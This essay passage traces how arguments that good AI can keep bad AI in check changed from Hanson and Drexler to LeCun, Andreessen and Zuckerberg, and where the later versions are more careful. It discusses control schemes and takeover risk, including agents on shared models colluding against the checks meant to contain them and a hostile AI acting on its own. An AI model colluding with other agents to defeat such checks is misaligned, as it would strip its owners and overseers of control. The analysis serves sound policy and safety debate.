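The earlier arguments had gaps too. Hanson stated only that no project would get a large lead. Altman assumed that AI could be controlled but did not defend that assumption, and LeCun later did much the same. Drexler addressed the most issues, and his checks could work even if no single system was trustworthy, but he said little about who would pay for the defenses.

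### From "if" to "will"

Hanson treated a runaway AI as unlikely but possible, and Alexander said openness made sense only if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Their conclusions could therefore change with the evidence. LeCun told TIME that the bad people would "always trail behind", and Andreessen saw "no question" that a world full of AI would be safer. Neither said how fast AI would have to improve for his forecast to fail.

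The argument also became a reason for particular policies. Drexler thought that automated AI research could stay spread across many groups or become concentrated in a few, and that each outcome would give policymakers different tools. Since 2023, people have used the argument to oppose a pause and licensing, and to support publishing model weights. People who are asked whether good AI can contain bad AI may therefore answer a policy question instead, such as whether to regulate Meta.

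The executives mostly discuss criminals and hostile states, whereas Drexler gave human criminals only a short paragraph, saying that AI could help both them and the people trying to catch them, and calling for more study. The executives' claims are easier to test because there are records of break-ins and patches, but success against criminals is little evidence of success against an AI acting on its own. Confusion between the two dangers is not new, since Altman's 2015 answer covered both in one sentence, as LeCun's slogan does.

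The largest change is in where the checks on AI come from. Drexler wanted engineers to decide which systems could communicate, what each could remember and which had opposing jobs. Zuckerberg expects checks to arise because billions of people with different goals will own agents. Those agents would remember past interactions, deal with each other repeatedly and run on a handful of models, all of which Drexler thought made collusion easier. Having owners with opposing goals would make collusion harder, but only as long as the agents kept acting in their owners' interests.

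Hanson had also relied on competition that nobody designed, but he used it to explain why one project would not get far ahead of the others. That is a weaker claim than saying competition would make all of them behave well.

### Why the argument changed

The audience partly explains this. Drexler's report, which is about 200 pages long, grew out of documents he shared with people already discussing AI safety, while LeCun was answering a magazine interviewer's questions. Anyone would leave out some conditions in an interview, but Andreessen and Zuckerberg wrote thousands of words and still left out important ones.

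Political disputes also gave speakers a reason to leave out the argument's limits. In 2015, no government was close to licensing AI models, but by the summer of 2023 people were fighting over proposals for a pause and for licenses. In that kind of dispute, a speaker who lists the conditions under which openness fails gives opponents material to use against the argument.

Many of the speakers also have money at stake in open or closed models. This is a reason to check what each leaves out, but it doesn't make any of their arguments false. Altman told Levy that OpenAI could focus on what was best for humanity because it wasn't a for-profit company, but his argument still had the gap that Alexander found.

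Experience gave people another reason to become more confident. In 2008 or 2015, nobody could point to an AI that protected anything important from another AI. By 2026, models had found thousands of software flaws, and Hugging Face had used AI to detect and investigate a break-in by AI agents. People can now forecast that good AI will help with computer security with fewer conditions than before, because it is already happening, but this experience gives little evidence about whether AI will help against engineered diseases.

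### Where the later versions are more careful

Some newer writers improved on the earlier arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor said what would prove them wrong and looked at each kind of attack separately. Garfinkel and Dafoe had taken a similar approach in 2019, outside the debate over superintelligence. In 2026, Zuckerberg considered an AI that gets 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, which is much easier to reason about than Altman's AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

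The newer versions also include more information about the people who have to do the work. Drexler expected civilization to mobilize enormous resources for a goal as important as its own security. That looks optimistic given the staff shortages at PHP and other open-source projects. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss funding and staff, and Anthropic published how many of the reported flaws had patches. Drexler's plan would need a similar account of the resources available and the work completed.

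Project Glasswing also exposed a conflict between Hanson's argument and Drexler's. Hanson counted on leaks and copying to stop any one project from dominating, while Drexler counted on defenders having time to prepare before a hostile AI could oppose them. But if rivals can copy a new model within six months, attackers can have it by then too, so faster copying leaves defenders less time to prepare.
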